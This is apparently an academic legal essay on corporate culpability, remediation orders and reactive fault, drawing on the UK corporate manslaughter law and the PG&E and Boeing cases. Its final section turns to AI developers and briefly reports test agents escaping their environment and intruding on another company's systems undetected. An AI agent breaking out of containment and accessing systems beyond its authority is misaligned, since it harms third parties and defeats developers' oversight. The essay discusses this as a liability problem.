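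*Corporate culpability* (Clarkson, 1998) begins with an argument from American law and economics that civil liability might be a better response than criminal prosecution to deaths and injuries caused by companies. Civil liability would suit a family that mainly needs money, but it would do less for one that wants a public judgment, since most companies can offer to settle. Gobert complains that settlements let a company "buy off" its victims and avoid a court ruling that condemns it. A remediation order is better in this respect, because the prosecutor has to prove in open court that the company's operations caused the death.

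de Sousa and Laufer (2022) start from the idea of a state committed to the rule of law, which it puts into practice by administering criminal justice. On that view, the state should judge serious wrongs itself, and a company's report on its own failings is a poor substitute. Laufer calls the result of failing to do this "undistributed" justice. Braithwaite would be less troubled, since he does not count retribution as a reason to punish. But he and Fisse had earlier argued that the more plausible theories of retribution can apply to companies, so they have reason to take the family's wish for a verdict seriously.

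The strongest answer to the family is that a conviction may not be possible. After the manslaughter case against P&O collapsed, the criminal court could not condemn the company or order it to change anything. Gobert suggests that if P&O had been convicted, a court could have made it research ways to prevent similar disasters. Under Fisse and Braithwaite's scheme, the court could have ordered this without a conviction.

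Where prosecutors can prove manslaughter, though, they should still be able to seek a conviction. Diamantis's "character theory" of corporate punishment may make a conviction less destructive, because it aims to correct the defects that led the company to offend rather than to make the company suffer. A court could then convict Calder of manslaughter and sentence it mainly to reform, giving the family a verdict without closing the factory. But this would not have helped the Zeebrugge families, because Diamantis's approach still requires a conviction. The condemnation objection is a good reason to keep manslaughter charges available for cases with enough evidence, but a much weaker reason to reject remediation orders in the others.

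### Scapegoats

Senior managers who want to blame a junior employee have power over both that employee and the company's investigators. Even if nobody lies, the investigators may stop once they find the person who made the last mistake before the death.

After the Erebus crash, Air New Zealand announced that the cause was pilot error and that the captain should never have been flying so low. The Royal Commission found that the captain had followed the computer's route, reasonably believing it was the one he had seen at a briefing 19 days earlier. It also decided that putting the full blame on the operations manager who had probably ordered the route change would be unjust. The commission listed ten factors behind the crash and concluded that it would not have happened if any one of them had been absent, whereas an investigation run by the airline might well have stopped at the first factor.

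A company's view of who is responsible for what may differ from the law's. *Varieties of Responsibility and Organizational Crime* (Braithwaite and Fisse, 1985) examined this problem through interviews with 30 head-office executives. At Calder, the finance director might be responsible for safety in the sense that nobody could buy a sensor without her approval, while the organisation chart gives the job to the fitter. A court that accepted the chart would wrongly punish the fitter.

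Ordinary punishment does not protect junior staff either. Gobert notes that after a heavy fine, the executives whose offences made the company guilty are likely to be the last to lose their jobs. The Law Commission was confident that no respectable company would keep the people responsible for a system that a jury had condemned. Gobert replied that many convicted executives had kept their positions and salaries, and some had been promoted. Under Fisse and Braithwaite's scheme, the company at least has to tell a court whom it disciplined and why.

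Gobert would let the company propose its own reforms, but if these were inadequate, the court could appoint experts at the company's expense and write the order using their advice. The investigation into who was to blame could work the same way. The experts would need to speak to junior employees without their managers present, since Calder's fitter is unlikely to accuse the finance director in front of her.

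Outside experts will not help much if the court only wants a plausible report. Laufer describes a "compliance game" in which companies and the government satisfy each other with compliance spending that often has little to do with obeying the law. The same could easily happen under a remediation order, with a worried board hiring expensive consultants and a busy judge accepting their report. Scapegoating is therefore a serious objection to letting companies investigate themselves without supervision, but a weaker objection to the scheme as a whole, because a court can supervise the investigation and reject its findings.

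### Contempt of court

If Calder ignored an injunction, a court could already punish it for contempt. A British inspector could also stop the presses without a trial, and prosecute the company if it kept running them. A new offence of disobeying a remediation order may therefore seem unnecessary.

This objection is correct about the offence, but it doesn't address the earlier stage of the scheme. A company can't be in contempt for disobeying an order that no court has made, and after a death a UK court may have no grounds for a remedial order or an injunction. Inspectors can deal with dangerous machines, but their notices are not designed to make a company find out why its managers ignored the danger, discipline them and compensate a family. Fisse and Braithwaite's scheme would let a criminal court order all of this once a prosecutor had proved the act element of the offence. If a legislature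 created that power, it could leave the courts to enforce their orders through contempt.

Fining a company for contempt may not get the work done, however, because the same managers remain in charge of the presses. Gobert would let the court appoint a "master" to run a company that did not carry out the order in good faith. The master would replace the chief executive, and the board would lose its powers until the company had met the terms. Gobert thinks the threat alone might prompt many companies to reform.

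Such a takeover would be extreme for a person, and even compulsory rehabilitation of a human offender raises difficult questions about autonomy. Gobert thinks these questions do not arise for a company, because it exists only with the state's permission and has no right to exist in a form that causes crime. That is a good answer for the company, but shareholders and employees could still suffer if the master ran the business badly. A court should probably start with a master whose powers cover only the dangerous part of the business, such as Calder's press shops.

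There is still one good argument for a separate offence, which is that a finding of contempt condemns only the disobedience. A legislature could create an offence of failing to correct the causes of a death, with a maximum fine that reflected the seriousness of the death. The conviction would then record the harm without finding that the company was guilty of manslaughter when the death happened.

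## What happened when companies were made to reform after deaths?

In April 2008, British courts gained the power to order reform after a corporate manslaughter conviction, but thirteen years later they had never used it. American prosecutors and judges demand reform more often, but two of their best-known attempts went badly. Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility, pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter while it was on probation for safety crimes. Boeing signed an agreement to reform after two air crashes. Prosecutors later found that it had broken the agreement, but it never stood trial.

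### Remedial orders in the UK

The Law Commission at first saw no need for courts to do more than fine a company, for example by making remedial orders. It considered the question briefly in the consultation paper that preceded its 1996 report. Several organisations strongly disagreed, including the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, the charity Victim Support, and Disaster Action, which represented bereaved families. Disaster Action argued that companies were "totally malleable", so courts could rehabilitate them in ways that would not work on a person. It also worried that workers, customers and taxpayers would end up paying the largest fines. Victim Support wanted companies to pay for safety improvements before they paid any fine.

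These responses changed the Commission's mind. Courts could already order a company convicted under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 to remedy the cause of its offence, as well as or instead of punishing it. But judges would have no experience of making such orders after a homicide conviction, and no equivalent of the pre-sentence report that helps them sentence a person. The Commission therefore wanted the prosecution to draft the order, much as a claimant seeking an injunction drafts one for the court. The company could then argue about the terms. Jefferson (1996), in *Corporate Criminal Liability*, questioned whether the proposed order would be effective and suggested that lawmakers also consider other sanctions.

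Parliament enacted a version of the proposal as section 9 of the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. Under the section, headed *Power to order breach etc to be remedied*, a court can order a convicted organisation to take specified steps to remedy:

- the gross breach of duty itself;
- anything that resulted from the breach and helped to cause the death;
- any deficiency in the organisation's health and safety policies, systems or practices that the breach seems to indicate.

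The Commission had not recommended the last of these powers, which may be the most valuable in a large organisation. A court that convicted Calder Pressings, the fictional company whose unguarded press killed an operator, could use this power to change the budget rules that let the finance director refuse safety repairs. Repairing the presses alone would leave those rules in place.

Parliament was more cautious than the Commission about who could apply for an order. The Commission would have let the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, apply. Under section 9, only the prosecution can, after consulting whichever enforcement authorities it considers appropriate. The judge can change the proposed terms but cannot make an order unless the prosecution has applied for one.

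Every order must have a deadline, which the court can extend if someone applies before it passes. The court can also make the organisation send the regulator evidence that it has done the work. An organisation that fails to comply commits an offence and can receive an unlimited fine. Section 9 does not provide for a monitor or make it an offence for directors to let the deadline pass.

Roper (2022), in *The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, counted 42 organisations prosecuted under the Act by April 2021. Of these, 29 were convicted, and none received a remedial order. The safety campaigner Mick Holder (2024), in *Deadly oversight*, reports later figures from the Crown Prosecution Service, which handles cases in England and Wales. They show 43 cases concluded between 2011 and 2024, with 32 guilty verdicts, but Holder does not cover remedial orders. Wood, Sanderson and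 Leeman (2026), in *Corporate Manslaughter*, describe five companies sentenced since 2022. The only penalties they list for the companies are fines, the largest of which was £2 million.

Roper's main explanation is that regulators should have dealt with the danger long before a case reaches court. An inspector can order improvements or stop the work within days of a death, whereas a manslaughter case usually takes years. The Paralympian Abdullah Hayayei was killed in an accident in 2017, and UK Athletics pleaded guilty over his death at least eight years later, far too late for an order to make equipment safe.

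The first conviction under the Act supports this explanation. In 2008, a pit collapsed on a geologist working for Cotswold Geotechnical, a company with eight employees. According to Northumbria University's *Corporate Manslaughter cases* (2017), the prosecution raised the possibility of a remedial order, but the judge thought it unnecessary because of what the HSE had already done. Sentencing practice also encourages companies to act early. The magazine Personnel Today reported that, under the Sentencing Guidelines Council's *Corporate Manslaughter and Health and Safety Offences Causing Death* (2010), a defendant should have corrected the specific failings by the time of sentencing. A company that has done so can expect a lower fine, and the court has less left to order.

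Roper concludes from the lack of orders that the safety system is working as it should. Most of the immediate dangers had probably gone by the time of sentencing. But section 9 also covers the policies and practices behind a death, and the lack of orders does not show that companies had corrected those. Cotswold fits Roper's conclusion poorly, because the company had ignored an HSE warning about unsupported pits before the geologist died. A better test would be whether safety records improved at the convicted companies that stayed in business.

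There may be few companies to study that were made to reform after a death. Roper found that 86% of the convicted companies were small, with a turnover of no more than £10 million, and that 16 of the 29 later went into liquidation or disappeared from the companies register. Some had stopped operating before they were sentenced, including Prince's Sporting Club, which was convicted after an 11-year-old girl died on a banana boat ride. Mobile Sweepers, whose employee died under a road-sweeping truck, had assets of only £12,000. Ordering companies like these to rewrite their safety policies would achieve nothing.

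Remedial orders would be more useful in large organisations, where responsibility for safety is spread across several departments, but such organisations are rarely sentenced for manslaughter. Roper found only one large company among the 29 convicted, but five large or very large organisations among the 13 that were prosecuted unsuccessfully. One of the 13, an English hospital trust, spent nearly £500,000 on its defence. In several other cases, prosecutors accepted a guilty plea to a health and safety offence and did not pursue the manslaughter charge. A court can then use its older power under the 1974 Act, but Roper's count does not show how often courts do so.

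Prosecutors may also not ask for a remedial order, and nobody else can. In the 2012 Lion Steel case, where an employee fell through a factory roof, they sought neither a remedial order nor a publicity order. Courts do sometimes make publicity orders, and by April 2017, seven of the 24 companies sentenced had received one. A publicity order is easy to draft because the prosecutor already knows the facts of the conviction. It is unsurprising that prosecutors don't apply for remedial orders, because to draft one they have to understand how the company works and what would make it safer, after they have already won the case.

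### Pacific Gas and Electric

On 9 September 2010, a gas pipeline belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. Federal accident investigators found that the pipe had contained a defective weld since 1956. PG&E's records wrongly described that stretch of pipe as seamless, and its safety programme had never found the defect.

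In August 2016, a federal jury convicted PG&E of five violations of pipeline safety law and of obstructing the accident investigation. None of these crimes was homicide. The following January, the court imposed the maximum fine of $3 million and five years of corporate probation, the longest term federal law permits. PG&E had to commit no further crimes, accept a monitor and spend up to $3 million advertising its conviction. Its staff had to do 10,000 hours of community service, including at least 2,000 by senior employees.

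PG&E had been on probation for less than a year when fires swept through northern California in October 2017. State investigators blamed its power lines for many of them. In November 2018, a worn hook broke on a transmission line that was almost a century old, starting the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E pleaded guilty in June 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. The fine was about $3.5 million, or roughly $42,000 for each manslaughter count. PG&E had meanwhile gone through bankruptcy and agreed to provide $13.5 billion in cash and shares for fire victims, so the criminal fine added almost nothing to what the fires cost it.

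The original probation conditions mostly concerned gas pipelines and business ethics. Judge William Alsup, who took over the case in 2017, tried to extend them to wildfires started by power lines, which were now killing people. In January 2019, he proposed that PG&E reinspect its entire electricity grid and remove every tree that could fall on a line. PG&E replied that this would cost between $75 billion and $150 billion and interfere with the work of its regulators.

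Alsup had already found that PG&E violated its probation by not telling its probation officer about a local prosecutor's investigation into one of the 2017 fires. In April 2019, he settled for less than he had wanted and ordered the company to obey the state's rules on clearing trees near power lines, carry out its own wildfire safety plan and keep accurate records of the work. The monitor would make unannounced inspections. He also barred PG&E from paying dividends until it had complied with the tree-clearing rules, but this was a weak threat because the company had suspended its dividend in 2017.

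The monitor's inspectors found dangerous trees that PG&E's contractors had missed, and unreliable records of which trees the contractors had cut. But PG&E did not always remove dangerous trees after they were identified. In September 2020, a pine fell on a PG&E line and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people. A worker had marked the tree for removal two years earlier. Local prosecutors charged PG&E with manslaughter again, but that case ended in 2023 with a $50 million settlement and no conviction.

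Alsup published a final report when PG&E's five-year probation expired in January 2022. By his count, the company had started at least 31 wildfires during the probation, which killed 113 people and burned almost 24,000 buildings. He called PG&E "a continuing menace to California" and wrote of the court's attempt to rehabilitate it, "I must acknowledge failure." He thought that PG&E relied too heavily on outside contractors to inspect its lines and clear trees, and that the state should consider breaking it up.

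His count does not measure the effect of probation. The 2017 fires came too early for even a good reform programme to have prevented most of them, and drought made fires more likely and more destructive. There was no comparable utility without a probation order, and the court's inspections may have prevented other fires. But the basic condition of probation was that PG&E commit no more crimes, and the company violated it 84 times in a single fire.

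PG&E's sentence also focused on the wrong danger for its first two years. San Bruno exposed poor records and neglected maintenance, and the part of the company that ran the power lines had the same weaknesses. If the court had asked in 2017 where else PG&E had old equipment and unreliable records, it might have looked at the transmission lines before the Camp Fire. Braithwaite made a similar argument about the contractor that cemented two oil wells which later leaked. There was more time to act in PG&E's case, since almost two years passed between the sentence and the Camp Fire.

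Alsup also had few ways of punishing PG&E if it did not cooperate. He could not jail a company, the maximum fines were tiny for one of its size, and millions of people depended on it for electricity. California's utility regulator had a better range of threats. As a condition of approving PG&E's exit from bankruptcy in 2020, it set up a six-step process that begins with closer oversight and can end with the company losing its licence. The process closely resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. In 2021 the regulator used the first step, which did not require a conviction, after finding that PG&E had not concentrated its tree work on the most dangerous lines.

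### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Before letting it fly again, the FAA required new training for crews and made Boeing change MCAS so that the software compared two sensors and could no longer overpower the pilots.

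The FAA had already dealt with the immediate cause of the deaths when prosecutors reached a deal with Boeing in January 2021. Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States because two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA officials who decided how much training airline pilots would need. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, the government suspended the charge for three years. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines, and to improve its system for preventing and detecting fraud. It would report on its own progress, without a monitor.

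The government had not consulted the victims' families. In 2022, Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that, under federal law, the people killed in the crashes were victims of Boeing's crime, but he later decided he had no power to rewrite the agreement.

On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term was due to end, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that the panel had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts meant to hold it in place. In May, the Department of Justice told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce an adequate compliance programme. Boeing said it had kept its promises. The agreement let the department alone decide whether Boeing had breached it, so prosecutors did not have to prove the breach to a judge.

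They could now prosecute Boeing on the original charge. Instead, they negotiated twice more.

| Deal | What Boeing would pay | Who would check its reforms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred prosecution agreement, January 2021 | $2.5 billion, including a $243.6 million criminal penalty | Boeing itself, reporting to prosecutors | Prosecutors declared a breach in May 2024. |
| Guilty plea, July 2024 | A further $243.6 million penalty and at least $455 million for safety and compliance | An independent monitor, for three years | The judge rejected the deal in December 2024. |
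| Non-prosecution agreement, May 2025 | A $243.6 million penalty, $444.5 million for the families and $455 million for safety and compliance | A compliance consultant | The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. |

The guilty plea would have given prosecutors most of what the first agreement lacked, including a conviction and a monitor. Many of the families opposed it because they wanted a trial. O'Connor rejected it because it gave the court too small a role in choosing and supervising the monitor, and because he objected to the government considering diversity in the choice. He set a trial for June 2025. A month before that date, the government agreed to drop the case in return for more money and further promises, arguing that the result of a trial was uncertain.

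American prosecutors need a judge's permission to drop a charge, but judges can refuse it only in very limited circumstances. O'Connor granted permission in November 2025 but made clear that he did not think the deal served the public. The Spanish blogger Wicho (2025), in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*, concluded that Boeing had probably escaped trial for good. The families' lawyers promised to appeal. The dismissal left Boeing with no conviction for its part in the crashes, just over seven years after the first one.

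Boeing's case is the closest real test of a demand to reform or face prosecution, and the threat proved much weaker when prosecutors had to carry it out. After they found that Boeing had breached its agreement, the company faced more than $1.1 billion in new payments and spending, and for a few months it was willing to plead guilty. But the government eventually accepted weaker outside supervision than it had negotiated in 2024. Boeing is one of two companies in the world that build most large airliners, and a conviction could have threatened its contracts with the US military. Braithwaite described the same problem at Pfizer.

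Under Fisse and Braithwaite's scheme, failing to reform would itself have been an offence. Prosecutors could have relied on the state of Boeing's compliance programme in 2024, without having to return to what two pilots told the FAA years earlier. But Boeing would have contested that charge too. "Adequate compliance programme" is a vague standard, and a jury might well have doubted that four missing bolts proved a failure to prevent fraud. The offence would have been much easier to prove if the original agreement had required something specific, such as a record of every part that workers removed and refitted during assembly.

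The FAA again moved faster than the prosecutors. Within three weeks of the Alaska Airlines accident, it had stopped Boeing from increasing production of the 737 MAX. It then gave the company 90 days to produce a plan for fixing its quality control. The production limit stayed in place until October 2025, when the FAA raised it slightly. The limit gave Boeing a direct financial reason to improve its factories without the FAA having to threaten to close the company.

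### Evidence from research

PG&E and Boeing are famous partly because their reforms failed. Companies that obeyed a court and had no more deaths would attract much less attention, so these two cases cannot show how often court-ordered reform works.

Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues looked for broader evidence in *What Works?* (2016), the review that Braithwaite relies on. They used meta-analysis, a statistical method, to pool the results of dozens of published and unpublished studies of attempts to reduce corporate offending. They divided the attempts into new laws, punishments, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these.

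Laws and punishments on their own had no clear effect. Regulatory policies looked more promising where inspections were consistent and inspectors cooperated with companies or taught them how to comply. Combining these measures had the most reliable effect. This fits the PG&E case, where a small fine and a general ban on further crimes achieved little, while regular inspections at least found dangerous trees.

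The evidence has serious weaknesses, though. Authorities usually inspect or punish companies they already suspect of having a problem, so these companies may differ from the rest in ways that researchers cannot fully correct for. Many studies also count offences from official records, and more inspections can uncover more offences even while a company is improving. The studies cover very different wrongs, from pollution to financial misconduct. A good result for a combination of measures does not show which of them worked, and the review did not separately test court-ordered reform after a death.

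Bertels, Cody and Pek (2014) studied court-ordered change more directly in *A Responsive Approach to Organizational Misconduct*. An ordinary fine goes to the government, but Canadian courts sometimes pass a "creative sentence", which puts most of the penalty into a project meant to repair harm or prevent more of it. The researchers conducted a detailed qualitative study of one such sentence and argue that this approach can rehabilitate an organisation, help it regain the trust of regulators and others in its industry, and make it less likely to reoffend.

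The study is good evidence of how a corrective sentence might work, but it doesn't establish that such sentences usually work. One case cannot show what the organisation would have done if the court had only fined it, or how long the improvement lasts. Creative sentences also tend to follow a guilty plea and negotiations with the prosecutor, so the companies that receive them are probably more willing to change than PG&E was.

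BP's history suggests that a company's commitment to reform can fade. In 2005, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. Holder recounts that BP paid $373 million to resolve this and other cases, and in 2007 an independent panel published a review of safety culture at BP's American refineries. In 2022, a fire killed two workers at BP's refinery in Toledo, Ohio. BP told federal investigators that it was unaware of any assessment of safety culture at Toledo since the panel's review. A five-year probation order made in 2007 would have expired a decade before the fire.

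### What did the law commissions recommend?

The Law Commission of England and Wales returned to corporate sentences in its 2022 review. It noted that the criminal courts' three main penalties are imprisonment, community sentences and fines. A company can receive only a fine, so courts impose one by default, whether or not it is likely to change anything. The Commission mentioned a water company that was fined £90 million for discharging untreated sewage. The judge complained that the company had failed for many years to respond to earlier court interventions.

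Fines are particularly awkward for public bodies. Judges have halved them for National Health Service trusts to avoid taking money from patient care, so a hospital and a business can pay very different amounts for similar failings. The Commission saw this as a reason to give courts additional measures.

Several of the organisations it consulted wanted those measures to include compulsory reform. The barristers' chambers 3 Raymond Buildings pointed out that, under present law, a company that makes a deferred prosecution agreement may have to accept supervision and prove that it is complying, while a company convicted at trial can pay its fine and face no further checks. The chambers suggested that courts might supervise convicted companies too. The Fraud Lawyers Association supported corporate rehabilitation orders, which would require a company to reform under supervision. Others thought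 the existing sentencing guidelines were good enough.

The Commission thought that sentencing law could explicitly aim to ensure good corporate governance and so prevent further offences. But it was wary of the word "rehabilitation", which might mean anything from new compliance procedures to replacing the company's managers or owners. It also decided against letting criminal courts dissolve companies, partly because a heavy fine can already put a company out of business. The sentencing reform on its final list of options was to make publicity orders available after any corporate conviction. These orders would publicise an offence without requiring anyone to correct its cause.

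The Australian Law Reform Commission went considerably further in *Corporate Criminal Responsibility* (2020), recommending that federal courts be able to order a convicted company to take corrective action, including disciplining staff and reforming its organisation. Fisse and Braithwaite had wanted courts to order much the same measures, but before any conviction. Under the Australian proposals, courts could also order companies to compensate victims, do work that benefits the community or stop particular commercial activities.

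The Australian commission also wanted courts to have the power to obtain a pre-sentence report on a company. In 1996, the English commission had made remedial orders depend on an application from the prosecution because judges would not know what to order. A pre-sentence report would help with this problem, because an expert could explain how the company is run, what it has already fixed and which changes it is still resisting. The judge could then write a specific order even if the prosecutor had not asked for one.

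## Why is an AI developer hard to convict, and what would reactive fault change?

At Calder, a court could identify the people whose decisions left the press unguarded, but there may be nobody comparable when an AI system causes harm. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this, and the company did not find out for about a week, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). A person who did the same would have committed a series of crimes, but Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, argues that no existing offence squarely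 fits what happened.

The act element is hard to prove because, in both English and American law, a company generally acts through people, and an AI agent is neither an employee nor a senior manager. The fault element is harder still, because the law recognises no state of mind in a machine. If the people who built the agent neither intended nor foresaw the harm, the prosecutor may have no guilty mind to attribute to the company.

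The existing rules still work when someone uses software to carry out a crime they have planned. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) describes online poster sellers who agreed to match prices and programmed their pricing software to do it. US prosecutors charged executives, and under *respondeat superior*, the collusion counted as the companies' own. But nobody writes out everything a modern AI model will do. Developers train it on examples, and it can behave in ways that none of them intended or could have predicted. Large teams build these models, so even if a flaw in the training caused the harm, it may be impossible to trace that flaw to one person's mistake. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (Diamantis, 2020) warned that companies would become more immune from liability as they handed decisions to algorithms.

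Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, use the term "Hard AI Crimes" for cases where a machine does something that would be a crime and no identifiable person is criminally to blame. They decide against punishing the machine itself, because that would require radical legal changes when milder reforms could achieve much the same. Weigend, in *Forms of Robot Liability*, adds that today's machines cannot feel punished or connect a punishment with what they did. A company's managers can respond to the threat of punishment, compensate victims and change how the company works.

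These cases may be less common than they sound. Petrin (2026) argues in *AI Accountability from the Outside In* that investigators can usually trace harm to failures in how a company designed, tested, deployed or supervised its AI. He identifies two narrow gaps: harm that nobody taking reasonable care could have foreseen, and offences that require an intention or knowledge that nobody had.

The second gap matters more for hacking than for a death, because corporate manslaughter in the UK does not depend on what anyone intended or knew. But it is unclear what duty of care a developer owes to someone using another company's product, and it is hard to prove that a developer fell far below normal standards when those standards are new and changing. P&O's prosecutors had much the same difficulty, although the industry was more than a century old.

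### Counting the AI's conduct as the company's

In a fictional case, a pharmacy chain called Harker's offers its customers an advice app. The app runs on a model from a developer called Fenwick AI, and a contractor has trained the model further on Harker's old medicine leaflets. The app tells a customer to double her dose of a blood thinner, and she dies. Nobody at any of the three companies knew it might give this advice.

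Diamantis would treat the app's advice as the conduct of any company that had substantial control over the AI and benefited substantially from it. The company in control can design the system carefully, watch for injuries, and change it or switch it off. He argues that it is also fair for whoever profits from the AI to bear the cost when it goes wrong. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) develops this into a theory of employment, under which a company would answer for an algorithm it controls and benefits from as if the algorithm were a human employee.

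The 2021 version supplies only the criminal act. A prosecutor would still have to prove fault, perhaps by comparing Fenwick with an average company, as Laufer suggests, or by inferring a guilty mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. If Fenwick's model had recommended dangerous doses in dozens of apps and Fenwick had kept selling it, that pattern would be good evidence of fault, but one death is much weaker evidence.

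Slabe objects that this approach ignores the quality of the company's safeguards, may need a pattern that is difficult and expensive to prove, and still requires the prosecutor to fit the AI's conduct to the elements of a crime. The first objection is valid against a rule that simply treats the AI as an employee, since American employers can be guilty however carefully they supervise their staff. It is weaker against the 2021 version, which leaves fault as a separate question so that courts can use a better test. The other two objections apply to both versions.

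Diamantis has since been cautious about all solutions of this kind. In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), he sets out criteria for any rule that makes a company answer for harm done by its algorithms, and finds that most of the available rules fail them.

### Reading a company's intention from its systems

Bant (2022), in *Guilty Corporate Minds*, looks for a company's state of mind in its systems, policies and practices, a model she calls systems intentionality. In her analogy, anyone watching a cook follow a cake recipe can tell that the cook means to make a cake and knows what flour is, even if the cook uses a food processor for one step. Bant argues that a court can likewise work out what a company intends and knows from the procedures it follows, even if it has automated some of them.

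This suits ordinary automation. If a bank's software charges customers every month for a service they never receive, and the bank has no procedure for finding and refunding these charges, the bank can't easily call them an accident. A trained model fits less well, because it may do things that nobody designed it to do. Fenwick was trying to produce safe medical advice, so one fatal answer is poor evidence that it intended to give dangerous advice.

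A court may learn more from Fenwick's procedures for testing and releasing the model. If its practice was to release every model on schedule, whatever the medical tests found, a court could reasonably conclude that Fenwick knew about the danger and accepted it, without having to find the manager who made that choice. Its procedure for handling complaints would be equally good evidence of reactive fault, because a developer that sends reports of dangerous advice to an inbox nobody reads has in effect decided not to respond to them.

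Bant's model also helps with writing an order. She argues that a delinquent company has to change its everyday systems and build in ways of checking and correcting them, and that replacing the board will not fix the company. In its 2022 review, the Law Commission thought her model might suit particular offences in future but left it out of its options for immediate reform. Prosecutors would therefore be asking a court to accept a new theory of the corporate mind and apply it to a new technology in the same case.

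### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe's solution, published in August 2026, is a new offence under which the company answers for its own failure to prevent the harm. The prosecutor would have to prove two elements:

- the conduct of an AI system caused harm above a threshold in the statute, whether or not the system can be said to have known or intended anything;
- the defendant developed and deployed the system, and using it inside the company counts as deployment.

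The company could still avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent its AI from causing such harm or materially assisting or encouraging it.

This is modelled on the UK offence of failing to prevent fraud. A large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Slabe's version does not require a human offender. American law has precedents too. In 1943 and 1975, the Supreme Court upheld convictions of senior officers for their employees' conduct, without requiring that the officers had taken part in it or known about it.

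Requiring the company to prove its precautions could have changed the result of the P&O trial, where the prosecution failed because no witness said the danger was obvious. This requirement also makes sense for an AI developer, which holds most of the evidence about its own testing. Slabe rejects strict liability, which would allow no such defence, because convicting a careful company would weaken the condemnation a conviction carries and could discourage useful work.

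An AI developer is hard to convict because it is hard to decide what precautions are reasonable. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed its tests and found three intrusions it had missed, and Meta made a similar disclosure. If several leading developers fail to contain their agents, each can argue that its precautions were normal. A court could find that normal precautions were inadequate, but it would need experts willing to say so.

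The second element may also be too narrow. Harker's deployed the app but did not develop the model, so it might fall outside Slabe's wording, even if it had ignored complaints about dangerous doses. A legislature could easily fix this by covering anyone who develops or deploys a system.

Slabe expects few convictions and hopes mainly to change how developers behave. After a conviction, a court could order remediation, such as withdrawing the model or building a compliance programme under supervision. But the order would come only after a trial about the developer's earlier precautions, and by then the developer might have replaced the model several times.

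### Judging the developer by its response

Reactive fault avoids most of the difficulty of proving a state of mind. Once Harker's tells Fenwick about the death, people at Fenwick have to decide what to do about the model, just as Calder's directors had to decide what to do about the presses. The prosecutor does not have to explain why the model gave the advice.

The act element remains a problem because Fisse's definition requires people acting for the company to commit the act, and here a model gave the fatal advice. Diamantis's test could fill this gap by supplying an act without fault, and reactive fault would supply the fault afterwards. A legislature could let a court make a remediation order against any company that substantially controlled and benefited from an AI system that caused a death.

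The table compares each step of Fisse and Braithwaite's scheme at Calder and at an AI developer.

| Step | At Calder | At an AI developer | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove the act element | Calder ran an unguarded press, which killed its operator. | The model gave the advice or took the action, and the law may not count this as the developer's act. | Fails without a new attribution rule |
| Decide whom to order | Calder employed the operator and controlled the press. | A developer, a deployer, someone who modified the model and a user may all have contributed. | Poor |
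| Investigate | Calder can find out who switched off the guard and why. | The developer can search its records and test the model, but may be unable to explain the model's behaviour fully. | Partial |
| Discipline those responsible | The plant manager knew that the guard was off. | Perhaps nobody did anything that deserves discipline, though someone decided how to test and monitor the model. | Partial |
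| Correct the cause | Calder replaces the sensors. | The developer can retrain the model or add safeguards, but the behaviour may return in another form. | Partial |
| Compensate the victims | Calder pays the family. | The developer can pay too, though the companies may argue about their shares. | Good |
| Report and accept checks | The monitor interrupts the beam and sees the press stop. | The monitor can ask the same question again, but one safe answer does not guarantee the next. | Partial |
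| Punish disobedience | The prosecutor needs the order, its deadline and the monitor's findings. | The same evidence is enough if the order sets a specific task. | Good |

The two worst mismatches arise before the court orders anything. A legislature could deal with the first by changing the law on attribution, but the second depends on the facts of each case.

The problem of the first death going unpunished is also worse for AI. A press can kill only the people near it, while one model may be advising millions of people at once, and many of them could be harmed before the developer hears about the first case. Slabe's offence would help by punishing poor precautions.

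### Developer, deployer, modifier and user

In 2015, an assembly robot at an American car plant entered an area it should not have entered and crushed Wanda Holbrook, a worker there. Her husband sued five robotics companies. Diamantis writes that the husband could not simply argue that one of them had killed her. He had to find an earlier careless act by one of them that had indirectly caused her death. When Diamantis described the case in 2021, none of the companies had settled.

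Civil courts have started to divide responsibility for AI by asking what each company did. Petrin describes a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its website chatbot gave. In a case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, a US court indicated that the supplier could also be liable because employers had delegated hiring decisions to its tool. The Workday ruling depended on anti-discrimination law, so it may not extend to a death. The cases suggest that neither developers nor deployers can count on the other to bear all the liability.

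A remediation order can assign each task to whoever can do it. Harker's could remove dosage advice from its app the same day, or send every dosage question to a pharmacist. Fenwick could retrain the model and warn other customers who use it for medical advice. The contractor could hand over the leaflets it used. If the customer had typed in the wrong dose, that might affect compensation, but Harker's would still have to fix an app that accepts an implausible dose without checking it.

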